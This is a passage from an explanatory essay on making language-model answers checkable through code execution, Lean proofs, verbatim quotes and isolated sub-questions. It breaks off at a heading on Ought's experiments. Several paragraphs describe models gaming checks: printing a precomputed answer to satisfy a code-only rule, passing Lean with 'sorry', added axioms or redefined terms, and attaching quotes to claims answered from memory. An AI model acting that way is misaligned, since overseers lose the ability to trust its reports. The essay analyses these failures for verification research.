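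On GSM8K, using programs raised Codex's score by 9 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 7 to 9 points. The much weaker CodeLlama-13B improved from 22.1% with chain of thought to 38.9% with Python. When a number in each problem was replaced with one of up to seven digits, GPT-4o also scored higher with programs.

The largest gain was on ZebraLogic. These puzzles describe a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, favourite colour, lunch and so on, and give clues that determine who lives where. With four houses and four features, there are 4! = 24 ways to arrange each feature and 24⁴ = 331,776 combinations. With six of each, there are about 10¹⁷. A solver can try values and backtrack when they conflict. GPT-4o, reasoning in prose, tended to apply one deduction after another and got stuck or made an invalid deduction.

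The declarative example showed GPT-4o how to turn each clue into one line of code. For instance, the clue that the person who likes red lives next to the person who likes yellow becomes `abs(red - yellow) == 1`, where `red` and `yellow` are house numbers. Without the example, GPT-4o tended to write a step-by-step procedure and skip steps, so it still did much of the reasoning itself and the solver only ran the result. With the example, the solver did the deduction, and a reader could check each line against its clue. The declarative prompt gave the highest accuracy as well as giving the reader more to check.

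The 43.5-point gain on ZebraLogic comes from an unequal comparison, because GPT-4o received an example for writing programs but none for reasoning in prose. Without the example, Python's lead over prose was 9.9 points and Prolog's was 0.7. GPT-4o also had up to ten attempts when its programs contained syntax errors, but on mid-sized puzzles, programs written with an example scored 84% with either one attempt or ten. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was not trained to reason at length as later models were, so a solver has more room to improve its results. The programs' scores fell from 75% on puzzles with four houses and four features to 12.5% on the largest puzzles, which had six of each.

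The result was the opposite on EntailmentBank, where each problem gives facts about science and asks whether a conclusion follows. GPT-4o lost 54 points when it had to express the problems in Prolog. Some of the loss reflects trouble with writing Prolog. On GSM-Hard, 80 of 1,319 problems still had no working Prolog program after ten attempts without an example. But He and Wang also found difficulties that better syntax would not fix.

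### What gets lost in translation

A solver uses only the rules in the program, while everyday language leaves many rules unstated. For example, He and Wang quote the fact that when plants absorb carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, the amount in the atmosphere falls. To apply this to a forest, a program also needs a rule that a forest contains plants, which a human reader would supply without thinking. Sentences with several clauses are also hard to convert into a program, as are claims about what is possible or necessary, which need special kinds of logic.

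Simple arithmetic problems have unstated rules too. Lyu and colleagues inspected 100 of their system's errors on GSM8K and attributed 49% to a wrong sub-question, 24% to wrong code and 12% to misreading the problem. In one problem, a man loses 1.25 pounds a week if he eats one breakfast and gains 1.75 if he eats another, and the task is to find the difference between his two possible weights after five weeks. The correct answer is (1.75 + 1.25) × 5 = 15 pounds. The model's program didn't give the loss and the gain opposite signs. A program that subtracts 1.25 from 1.75 and multiplies by five would return the wrong answer, 2.5, without making an arithmetic error.

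Suppose the 2025 report says that the profit of 30 includes 8 from selling a warehouse, and the user asks whether the company's ordinary business became more profitable. A program that uses 30 prints "yes" and one that uses 22 prints "no". The interpreter runs both correctly. Whether to include the warehouse sale is a judgment the model makes before any code runs.

Requiring a source for each constraint is one way to catch bad translations. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) have a small model translate an ordering puzzle into constraints and attach to each one the phrase it came from. A checker compares each constraint with its phrase and makes simple repairs, such as swapping two items when the phrase shows that the model reversed them. A solver then finds the order.

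On 120 puzzles, Qwen3-4B scored 93.3% with the full system, but only 27.5% when its translations went to the solver without the source checks and repairs. About 39% of those translations did not run, and more than half of the rest produced a wrong order. Answering directly scored 31.7%, and voting over five answers scored 28.3%. The full system called the model once, instead of five times for voting, but used slightly more tokens (703 against 619). Its 65-point lead over voting is probably inflated, because baseline answers were limited to 128 tokens each, too few for much reasoning, while the limit for the translation was at least 1,024.

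The solver's benefit also varied with the puzzle and the model. On puzzles whose rules apply to whole groups of items, Qwen3-4B did better answering directly (85.0%) than with the solver (81.7%). Another small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, fell from 18.3% to 4.2% on the same puzzles when it used the solver, because its translations were poor.

### Reasoning in code from start to finish

A model that writes a program in one go has to get it right before seeing any results. Tool-integrated reasoning lets the model alternate between prose and code and read each output before continuing, but it also lets the model calculate in prose instead of code. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) points out that models often finish a calculation in prose and run code only to confirm it. They also make arithmetic mistakes in prose and copy the wrong number into the next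 block of code, where the interpreter cannot detect the error.

Their method, THINC, allows the model one short plan in prose. After that, it writes only code until it gives its answer. A complete run has the form

q, t, c₁, o₁, c₂, o₂, …, c_N, o_N, a

where q is the question, t the plan, each c a block of code, each o the output of that block, and a the final answer. Ordinary tool-integrated reasoning would have a new passage of prose before every block.

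Hwang and colleagues give an example problem from a 2026 mathematics competition that asks how many integers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for some pair of different positive integers a and b. The plan rewrites the expression as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1 and proposes a search. The first code block tries pairs of numbers and prints 70. The second revises the loop, prints 70 again and lists the values. The remaining three count odd and even values, recount using the rewritten expression, and list numbers that the search did not reach. The model then answers 70, which is correct.

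A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote solutions in this format to serve as training data. The 12,200 solutions kept for training all reached the right answer, ran without errors, had at least three blocks and used less than half their tokens on the plan. Two small models first learned to imitate these solutions. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

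| Version | 4-billion-weight model | 1.7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in prose | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Told to use Python, no training | 62.6% | 29.8% |
| After imitation training | 48.1% | 18.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 42.8% |

Prompting the larger model to use Python in the ordinary way lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error. This figure does not measure the effect of banning prose after the plan. Imitation training made accuracy much worse, and at that stage the format appeared to lower it by 17 points, but reinforcement learning then raised accuracy by 30 points.

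The final model beat the starting model by 13 points, but not all of that gain can be attributed to the format. Only the final model received extra reinforcement learning on mathematics, and Hwang and colleagues did not give the same training to a version that reasons only in prose. The closest comparison is with ASTER-4B, which another group trained from the same starting model to mix prose and code. According to Hwang and colleagues, the two models also had teachers of similar ability and the same kind of reinforcement learning.

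ASTER scored 73.8%, about four points less than THINC. It also used more tokens per problem (15,400 against 13,500) and called the interpreter more often (11.1 times against 6.1). THINC led by 7 to 10 points on two of the five sets and by about 2 points or less on the others. The uncertainty on each average is over 4 points. The results are good evidence that reasoning in code need not be less accurate than mixing prose and code, and weaker evidence that it is more accurate.

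THINC often recovers from errors, even though it has no prose in which to rethink its approach. In runs where the first three code blocks all failed, it still reached the right answer at least 64% of the time. ASTER did so 52.1% of the time after a single failed block, though the two models may have failed on different problems. Outside mathematics, on a test of graduate-level science, THINC scored 66.5%, almost the same as its starting model in prose (66.3%) and three points above ASTER. Results so far cover only small models, and mostly problems with a numerical answer that code can search for.

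### Does an answer in the output prove reliance?

Hwang and colleagues report that in 99.2% of THINC's runs, the final answer appeared in the output of at least one code block. The figure was 88.4% for ReTool and 74.3% for rStar2-Agent, two models that mix prose and code. The researchers conclude that THINC's answers come from the interpreter.

The measure is too lenient to establish this. In the competition example, the second block printed all 70 values its search found, from 5 to 99. If the model had then answered 41, the answer would have counted as coming from the interpreter, because 41 is in the list. An answer would also count if the model worked it out in its plan and had the code print it as a constant.

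One of the sample solutions Hwang and colleagues gave the teacher model has a related gap. The problem asks for the smallest k such that every colouring of a 100 × 100 grid with at most 104 cells of each colour has a strip of k cells containing at least three colours. The program examines only colourings made of rectangular blocks, and a comment states the rule for such blocks. The solution answers 12, which appears in the output as a label for one of the tested cases. No code checks whether other colourings require a larger k, so the general answer depends on an argument the model never wrote down.

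Comments also allow prose despite the rule against it. The teacher was prompted to put its reasoning in short code comments, and in the competition example, a comment contains the argument for when the loop may stop. The interpreter ignores comments, but the model reads them when it writes the next block. Each block also runs in a fresh process, so the teacher had to copy earlier results into later blocks, and the format doesn't ensure that a copied number matches the earlier output.

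A direct test would change one of the code's outputs, for example from 70 to 68, and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Hwang and colleagues' two measures, lines of code and answers found in the output, don't involve such a change. A good reasoner might notice the discrepancy and recompute, so the test would have to alter every output that bears on the answer. Alternatively, the system could ignore the model's closing statement and return only what the last code block prints, as Faithful CoT does. The answer would then depend on the code, but the code could still print a constant instead of computing the answer.

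Strong models have more opportunity to satisfy a code-only rule by printing an answer they reached without the code. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on mathematics problems under several rules. One rule required the model to put all its reasoning in executable code, and the code's output counted as the answer. Another required it to answer with no visible reasoning. Under that second rule, Gemini solved 67% of problems from the AIME, a US competition. A model that can do this could write code that only prints the result.

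Su and colleagues mainly tested how models perform when the token budget runs short. They measured how many tokens each model used in each condition, then cut the limit to a fraction of that. At 30% of its normal budget, Gemini solved 43% of problems when it reasoned in code and none when it reasoned in English comments, while Grok solved 90% in both. Because each limit was relative to what that format normally used, the two formats did not get equal numbers of tokens. The percentages move in steps of about 3.3 points, which suggests the test had only 30 problems.

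*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email and banking software. Unlike THINC and the code-only condition, CaMeL records where values came from. Its interpreter tracks the origin of every value the agent handles and can block an action if, for example, a payment address came from an untrusted message. On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected system, and it typically used almost three times as many tokens.

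### Proof checkers

In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean check a chain of steps much more strictly. A person or a model writes both a theorem and its proof as code. Lean accepts the theorem only if every step of the proof follows from Lean's axioms (the basic assumptions of its logic) or from theorems it has already checked.

A model's proof can also compile in Lean without proving the intended result. It may leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, add the desired result as an axiom, or define a term so that the theorem no longer means what its name suggests. Lean can list all the axioms a theorem depends on, which exposes the first two, but someone has to read the statement and its definitions to catch the third. Lean can confirm that 30/250 is greater than 20/200, but it cannot check whether the company's profit was 30.

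The drawback of a proof checker is that every step must be explicit, including those a mathematician would skip. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents proved the theorem in Lean in August 2026. In October, a company did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that a team led from Tsinghua University had already formalised four theorems used in that classification.

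| Result | AI effort | Length of formal code | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days, dozens of agents | 13 million lines | community project begun in 2024, expected to take years |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 24 days, dozens of agents | 43.1 million lines | original proof of about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians |
| Four theorems used in the classification | about 7 months | 994,000 lines | 15 people for 6 years to formalise one of the four |

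The entries in the last column measure different things. The 15,000 pages reflect the work of finding and writing the original proof, which the AI agents did not have to repeat. The last row is the closest comparison, because both the people and the AI system were turning a published proof into formal code. The AI system formalized that theorem and three more in roughly a tenth of the time.

The agents used about six billion output tokens for Fermat's Last Theorem, or some 200,000 for each of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof. Andrew Wiles had already published a 129-page written proof in 1995, so all of this computation was extra. But experts spent months checking the written proof, and one of them found a serious gap in the first version that took Wiles a year to repair. Formal checking can also find errors that experts have missed. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized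 in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in one of the published arguments, which they avoided by taking a different route.

Nobody is going to read a 13-million-line proof, so the reader has to trust the checker. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed that a bug in Lean, since fixed, let it accept a bogus proof of the theorem that was only a few lines long. Anthropic had also run its own proof through two independent checkers and used software to confirm that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's main public library. With these precautions, a reader only has to verify one short statement and three standard axioms personally.

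A checked proof lists what the theorem depends on but not how anyone found the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning, which the proof does not contain. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned route after another pointed out a mistake. On the sixth day, an agent reread the finished part of the proof to work out which of two arguments by the mathematician Barry Mazur the team had followed. It concluded that they had used his 1977 argument, not the 1978 one that it thought people usually cite.

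This missing history matters little in mathematics. If a theorem follows from the axioms, it still follows whatever further facts are added, so leaving out inconvenient evidence cannot mislead a reader. But an omitted footnote about a warehouse sale could reverse a conclusion about a company.

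## What does it cost to tie every claim to a quoted source?

Interpreters and proof checkers only work on questions that can be written as code. Many questions about documents need prose answers, such as what a report says about next year's prospects or which treatment a medical guideline recommends. A system can make these answers checkable by attaching a source to every claim, ideally with a quote short enough to read on the spot. However, the quotes may not support the claims.

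### Four ways to attach a source

Four designs would handle the earlier margin question differently. The sentences from the two reports are again "Revenue was 200 and profit was 20" for 2024 and "Despite a slow spring, the company made a profit of 30 on revenue of 250" for 2025. The designs appear in order of how much they guarantee about the source's role.

In post hoc attribution, a model writes "The margin rose from 10% to 12%", and a separate search then looks for passages that match the finished sentence. The search can find both report sentences even if the model answered from memory.

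A model that cites while writing has the reports in its context and generates the citation markers along with the text. The reports may have shaped the cited sentence, but nothing guarantees that they did, because the model predicts a marker the same way it predicts any other token.

Constrained copying guarantees that quotes match the source word for word. Once the model opens a quote, software blocks every token that would not continue a passage in the chosen document. After "the company made a profit of", the only option left is "30", so the model cannot misquote the figure. The text before the quote is unconstrained, so the model can still make a claim the quote doesn't support, such as that the margin fell.

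In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin et al., 2024), a model first selects passages from the documents, plans which passages belong in which sentence, and then writes each sentence from its assigned passages. If the prompt for a sentence contains only "Revenue was 200 and profit was 20" and "a profit of 30 on revenue of 250", changing 30 to 22 should change the sentence. GenerationPrograms applies the same principle with a tree of modules. The guarantee that a sentence depends on its assigned passages is weaker if the prompt only marks those passages and leaves the rest of the document visible.

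### Early systems and their scores

*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick et al., 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered questions from web pages and gave a supporting quote. Human raters judged its answers good and well supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of questions that asked for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which it was least confident, these figures rose to 90% and 80% of the answers it still gave. Out of 100 factual questions, it would then give about 60 good answers and 7 bad ones, instead of 80 good and 20 bad.

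Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, and most later studies use its two citation scores. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

If a system writes that the margin rose from 10% to 12% and cites the two reports with those figures, plus a press release about a new office, its recall is 1 and its precision is 2/3. The F1 score, which combines them, is 2 × (1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8. If it cites only the 2025 report, its recall is 0, because that report doesn't include the 10% figure. None of these scores measures whether the answer is right or whether the system relied on the passages it cited. On ELI5, ALCE's set of questions that need long explanations, even the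 best models of 2023 lacked full citation support about half the time.

### Citing during or after writing

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches, using the small open model Llama-3.1-8B for nearly every method. They define citation correctness as the F1 score just described, measured against the sources each dataset lists as right. Coverage is the share of those sources that appear in the response. The table gives the results for their basic retrieval methods.

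| Dataset | Cites while writing: correctness / coverage / seconds | Cites afterwards: correctness / coverage / seconds |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 31.9% / 34.0% / 6.5 | 34.0% / 62.0% / 9.1 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7% / 57.7% / 5.5 | 9.3% / 78.0% / 5.8 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% / 80.2% / 4.1 | 27.2% / 81.4% / 10.1 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 76.9% / 70.2% / 3.0 | 67.1% / 75.4% / 2.8 |

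Citing after writing gave higher coverage on all four datasets, while citing during writing was more correct on three of them. The trade-off was sharpest between two more elaborate methods on FEVER. One that reasons step by step before citing reached 94% correctness and 27% coverage, while one that repeatedly searches for evidence after drafting reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage.

Neither approach was consistently faster. Basic post hoc citation took more than twice as long as the alternative on REASONS, but on ALCE the elaborate post hoc method took 6.1 seconds, compared with 17.2 seconds for its step-by-step counterpart.

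The coverage figures should be treated with caution because the paper defines coverage and recall almost identically, yet the elaborate post hoc method scored 75% on one and 32% on the other on ALCE. A post hoc method without search also scored 88% for correctness on ALCE, more than twice the score of any method with search, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that retrieval matters most. The human ratings are easier to interpret. Annotators found that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of outputs with post hoc citations and 69% of outputs with citations made during writing.

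A search run after an answer is written can find good evidence even though it contributed nothing to the answer. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had a model answer factual questions from ASQA, then retrieved sentences that matched each sentence of the answer. The retrieved sentences matched the evidence marked in the documents with an F1 of 75.1, compared with 61.9 for the best method that quoted while writing. ASQA makes the search easy because each question came with fewer than two documents on average. On biomedical questions, the same search scored only 16.8.

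### What citing does to the answer

*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) compared news summaries and long answers written with and without citations. It scored them with BLEURT, which estimates how close a text is in meaning to a reference text. Telling the model to cite in ALCE's format lowered the BLEURT score from 43.0 to 38.2 on summaries and from 60.5 to 56.8 on long answers. Word overlap with the reference did not fall on summaries, and its fall on long answers was within the margin of error. This suggests that prompting a model to cite makes its answers slightly worse, although resemblance to a reference is only a rough measure of accuracy.

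Training a model to cite can also make its answers worse. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on synthetic answers that contained citations, and its answers were less correct than those of a version trained without the citations. They suggest that markers such as [1] carried little meaning in the model's original training, so learning to produce them draws its attention away from the content.

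Their remedy ties each marker to the content of the document it points to by setting the marker's numerical representation to the average of the representations of the document's words. To choose a document to cite, the model compares its current internal state with these averages. The table shows results averaged over ALCE's three datasets.

| Llama3-8B | Answer correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
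| Told to cite, no further training | 22.1 | 35.3 |
| Trained on cited answers, ordinary markers | 22.1 | 32.8 |
| Trained on the same answers, C2-Cite markers | 24.3 | 53.2 |

Ordinary training on cited answers therefore did no better on average than a prompt, while the new markers improved both scores. At least part of the loss seems to come from how the model learned to cite, which a better method can change.

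*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's claims before it writes the final answer, without changing the model itself. The model drafts an answer, and a second model deletes statements that do not follow from the passages they cite. The first model then answers again from each useful passage separately, the second model filters those answers too, and the first model merges what is left. Across five small open models, citation F1 averaged 56.0, compared with 46.7 when the models were simply prompted to cite, and correctness over four datasets stayed at about 27.

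On ELI5, however, correctness fell for all five models, from an average of 13.6 to 11.8. A filter that keeps only what a passage states probably deletes correct explanations along with errors. With five passages per question, the method also calls the main model 7 to 12 times, compared with once for ordinary prompting. It does not check the final merged text.

### Making the quotes exact

Models often change a few words in quotes they present as verbatim. Yeginbergen and colleagues built FullCite, which requires a document identifier and a quote from that document for every claim, and tried it in three settings. The first relies on the prompt alone. The second uses constrained copying and restarts up to three times if the model breaks the format.

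The third setting, called "posthoc", repairs quotes that the model has already written. Despite its name, it does not look for sources for a finished text. If a quote is slightly wrong, software replaces it with the most similar passage in the cited document, provided that at least 70% of the distinct words in the two combined appear in both.

The repair can conceal a misreading. Suppose the model misreads the 2025 profit as 80, claims a margin of 32%, and quotes "the company made a profit of 80 on revenue of 250". This quote and the real passage share 9 of their 11 different words, or 82%, so the software would replace the quote with the real passage, which gives the profit as 30. The quote would then be exact but contradict the claim. A careful reader would notice the contradiction, but someone who only checked that the quote was real would not.

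With Qwen3-8B on ASQA, the quotes' F1 score against the marked evidence rose from 12.8 with the prompt alone to 55.1 with constrained copying and 61.9 with repair. But with Gemma-3-12B on biomedical questions, both stricter settings lowered the score from 28.8 to about 21.

The stricter settings also left many questions unanswered. FullCite returns a fixed refusal when every retry fails, which happened about 40% of the time on ASQA. The researchers had already removed around 350 ASQA questions, mostly because the documents contained no explicit evidence for an answer, so a system would presumably have to refuse more often on the original set. GopherCite declined the questions on which it was least confident, whereas a FullCite refusal means only that the model failed to produce a valid quote.

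Scores for the answers themselves depend heavily on the baseline. These scores are F1 for yes/no questions and overlap with a reference answer for the others.

| Questions | No citations | Quotes by prompt | Repaired quotes | Constrained quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, factual | 12.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| Biomedical, yes/no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| Biomedical, factual | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
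| Expert questions, yes/no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.5 |

Compared with answering without citations, constrained quoting appears not to reduce performance, and may even improve it, except on the expert yes/no questions. But the uncited baseline is suspiciously weak. It scored 38.6 on the biomedical yes/no questions, where random guessing would score about 50 if the two answers were equally common.

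Compared with prompting the model to quote, the constraint lowers scores by 14 points on ASQA and by 18 to 22 on yes/no questions, but raises them by 10 on biomedical factual questions. Yeginbergen and colleagues discount the prompted model's lead on yes/no questions because it often answered them without citations. That is fair if the aim is a cited answer, but for a user who wants the right answer, those points are still part of what is lost by enforcing the quotes.

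### How much text to cite

A quote can be exact and still too short to support a claim. "It made a profit of 30" does not identify the company or the year, which may appear a sentence earlier. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this by dividing documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences for models to cite. The models always saw the whole document, so only the block size changed.

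Larger blocks include more text in each citation, so the researchers compared only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences. Citation F1 was lowest with the smallest blocks and usually peaked with blocks of four or eight sentences. Moving from the smallest blocks to the best size raised F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. The next table pools all statements for each model, which makes the best block size larger for most models.

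| Model | Best block size for citations | Gain in citation F1 | Answer correctness, single sentences | Answer correctness, best block size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 27.8% | 63.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 58.8% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32 | 25.5% | 71.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 | 18.2% | 59.0% | 61.6% |

Requiring sentence-sized citations thus made little difference to whether answers were right, while the citations themselves scored much worse.

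The gain in citation F1 probably overstates the benefit to a reader, because Wang and colleagues count a block as correct if anything in it is relevant. If a model cites eight neighbouring sentences separately and three are relevant, its precision is 3/8. If it cites the same eight sentences as one block, its precision is 1, although the reader has the same text to go through.

The researchers answer that recall, which considers all the cited text together, is not affected by this problem and also varies with block size. Recall peaked at a block size smaller than the largest available in 15 of 16 comparisons. This is good evidence that very large blocks do harm, but it does not show how much of the gain from small to medium blocks is real. In one comparison with GPT-OSS-120B, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence blocks to 0.85 with sixteen-sentence blocks, so the lenient scoring rule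 could have contributed a lot to the increase.

The researchers did not time readers. While labelling 200 statements by hand, they had the impression that they often needed to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and that with blocks of 16 sentences or more, the effort went into finding the relevant part.

### Exact quotes that cover only part of a claim

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well 14 models from six companies can back up medical answers with quotes. They used four clinical guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A model wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total: one asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one about how to discuss the options with a patient. For each question, every tested model received the same guideline sections and was told to answer in two or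 three short sentences, with a short verbatim quote after each claim.

Scoring filters the claims in stages. A model first picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim. Software then checks whether a citation follows each claim and whether the quote appears in the cited section, allowing for ellipses and differences in formatting. Finally, a judge model reads only the question, the claim and its quotes, and decides whether the quotes support every point in the claim. The table shows the results at each stage for eight of the models tested, as percentages of all the claims each model made.

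| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quote | Fully supported by its quotes | Fully supported after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
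| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and gave an exact quote for 645. The judge found full support for 244 of these, partial support for 399 and no support for two. Partly supported claims usually contained a detail that was missing from the quote. In one answer, Opus 5 recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, but its quote included only the dose and the purpose, not the week. A claim that the margin rose from 10% to 12% would also be only partly supported by a quote from the 2025 report alone.

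Claim length explains some of the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. Long claims need more evidence, and just over half of Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But there was still a gap among claims under 25 words, where 81% of GPT-5.4's claims had full support, compared with 59% of Opus 5's.

GPT-4.1-mini's 13.2% has a different cause. The model tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, and the scoring credits a citation only to the nearest claim before it. When a citation could count for up to five preceding claims, the share of claims with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3%. But with the citations grouped at the end, a reader would have to work out which quote belongs to which claim.

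The exact percentages depend on the judge, but the large difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 remains under a stricter one. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing the main judge's verdicts. Both accepted all 30 claims it had rated fully supported, and they would have raised four or five of the 30 it had rated partly supported to fully supported. If the same share of Opus 5's partly supported claims were raised, about 46% of its claims would count as fully supported. Grok 4.3, the stricter judge, rated 30% of Opus 5's quoted claims and 64% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported, compared with 38% and 77% from the main judge.

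Most of the missing evidence was available. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the same guideline sections for it, Opus 5's figure rose to 85.1%. A judge first had to identify the incomplete claims, and the search then took about three extra calls for every two questions, each with all the sections in context. Software confirmed that the new quotes were real, but no second judge confirmed that they completed the support, so 85.1% may be somewhat too high.

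A simpler fix was to change one instruction in the prompt, asking for a passage that supports every point of the claim instead of a short passage. With this change, Opus 5 reached 54.0% and GPT-5.4 reached 88.2%, but GPT-4.1-mini got worse, falling to 8.3%. The quotes grew by about a quarter on average across all models. Opus 5 scored 37.1% in the first run with the original prompt, but 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeats, so its true gain is probably smaller than the 17 points the first run suggests.

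These results measure how often the quotes fully supported the claims. The researchers did not score whether the medical advice was right or compare the answers with ones written without quotes, so the 37.1% does not mean that quoting made Opus 5's answers worse. Performance would suffer if a system showed only claims that its quotes fully support. With the original prompt, such a system would delete 63% of Opus 5's claims and 24% of GPT-5.4's. With the additional search, it would delete 15% and 7%. The test also favoured the models, since the questions came from the guidelines and nearly always had an answer there.

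### From support to reliance

A model may not have used a quote to produce a claim, even if the quote is exact and supports every point of the claim. Wallat and colleagues' experiment with planted phrases pointed to this problem in ordinary citations, and exact copying does not prevent it. For example, a model may have learned from its training data that the usual blood pressure target is below 130/80. It could write this down, then find the sentence in the guideline and copy it perfectly, and the result would count as a complete success in the clinical funnel.

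The search for better quotes has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues take its success as a sign that the models based many claims on the sections they had read, but the guideline would support a remembered claim just as well. When memory and source agree, a quote doesn't help the reader tell which one the model used. Editing the target in the guideline, for example to 135/85, would make the difference visible. A model that answered from memory would then have to put an exact quote with 135/85 next to its claim of 130/80, or find something else to quote.

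Neither post hoc attribution nor constrained copying can close this gap. Post hoc attribution searches for sources only after the answer is written, and constrained copying restricts the quote but not the claim. Attribute First narrows the gap by restricting the material the model writes from, but the evidence on how this affects performance conflicts.

Hirsch and colleagues, some of whom helped create the original method, found that its answers were about as good as uncited ones. The method scored slightly higher on word overlap with the reference and about two points lower on BLEURT. Its prompts were 90% longer. On long answers, the cited text supported 88% of individual facts, compared with 51% for ALCE-style citations, and a reader had to check about 43 content words rather than the more than 2,300 required by ALCE's citations to whole documents.

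Yu and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, ran Attribute First on Llama3-8B and found an average correctness of 10.9, about half the 22.1 for just telling the model to cite. Most of the loss came on ASQA and on questions that require a list of answers, where correctness fell from 18.6 to 3.6. On ELI5 it rose slightly. A small model may be bad at selecting evidence and planning, and it can't recover an answer if it fails to select the evidence for it. If so, a stronger model should lose less correctness, but neither study tested one of the strongest models of late 2026.

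Short selections also lose context. Hirsch and colleagues rewrote each fact to make sense on its own, with names in place of words like "they", then checked by hand and found that Attribute First's passages supported only about 54% of the rewritten facts. "A profit of 30 on revenue of 250", for example, names neither the company nor the year. Including the surrounding sentences would help the reader, but it would also give the writer more material that might influence the answer without anyone noticing.

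None of these designs stops the writing model from drawing on its training. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Hennigen et al., 2023) proposes a method that comes closer for names and figures that a source lists in a table. The model writes a placeholder, such as "a profit of {profit_2025}", and software fills in the value from the source. If the value in the source changes from 30 to 22, the printed figure changes too, regardless of the model's training. The model still writes the words around the placeholder, so "profit jumped to {profit_2025}" would still contain the word "jumped" after the figure fell.

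## What does it cost to answer sub-questions in isolation?

A model that can see both the question and the evidence can choose an answer first and then look for quotes that support it. One way to prevent this is to split the question among several workers, people or models, and show each one only a small part of it.

Suppose the user who asks about the company's margin adds, "I'm fairly sure it went up." One worker receives the 2024 report and a request for that year's revenue and profit. Another receives the 2025 report and the same request. A third receives only the four numbers and has to determine whether 30/250 is greater than 20/200. None of them receives the user's comment, so even a worker inclined to please the user couldn't tell whether to report a higher or lower profit for 2025.

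Researchers call this approach factored cognition. Andreas Stuhlmüller set out the idea in 2018 at Ought, a non-profit he had founded. The hypothesis is that people or models can solve complex problems by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained sub-tasks. According to *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a sub-task is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing the wider context. For instance, someone could help with a hard physics problem without knowing that it was about physics.

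Isolation, like the earlier designs, does not stop a model from answering from memory. Whoever writes the sub-questions also sees the whole question, as the planner does in GenerationPrograms, and can suggest a conclusion through the wording. For example, "How large was the record profit in 2025?" assumes that the profit was a record.

### Ought's experiments with people

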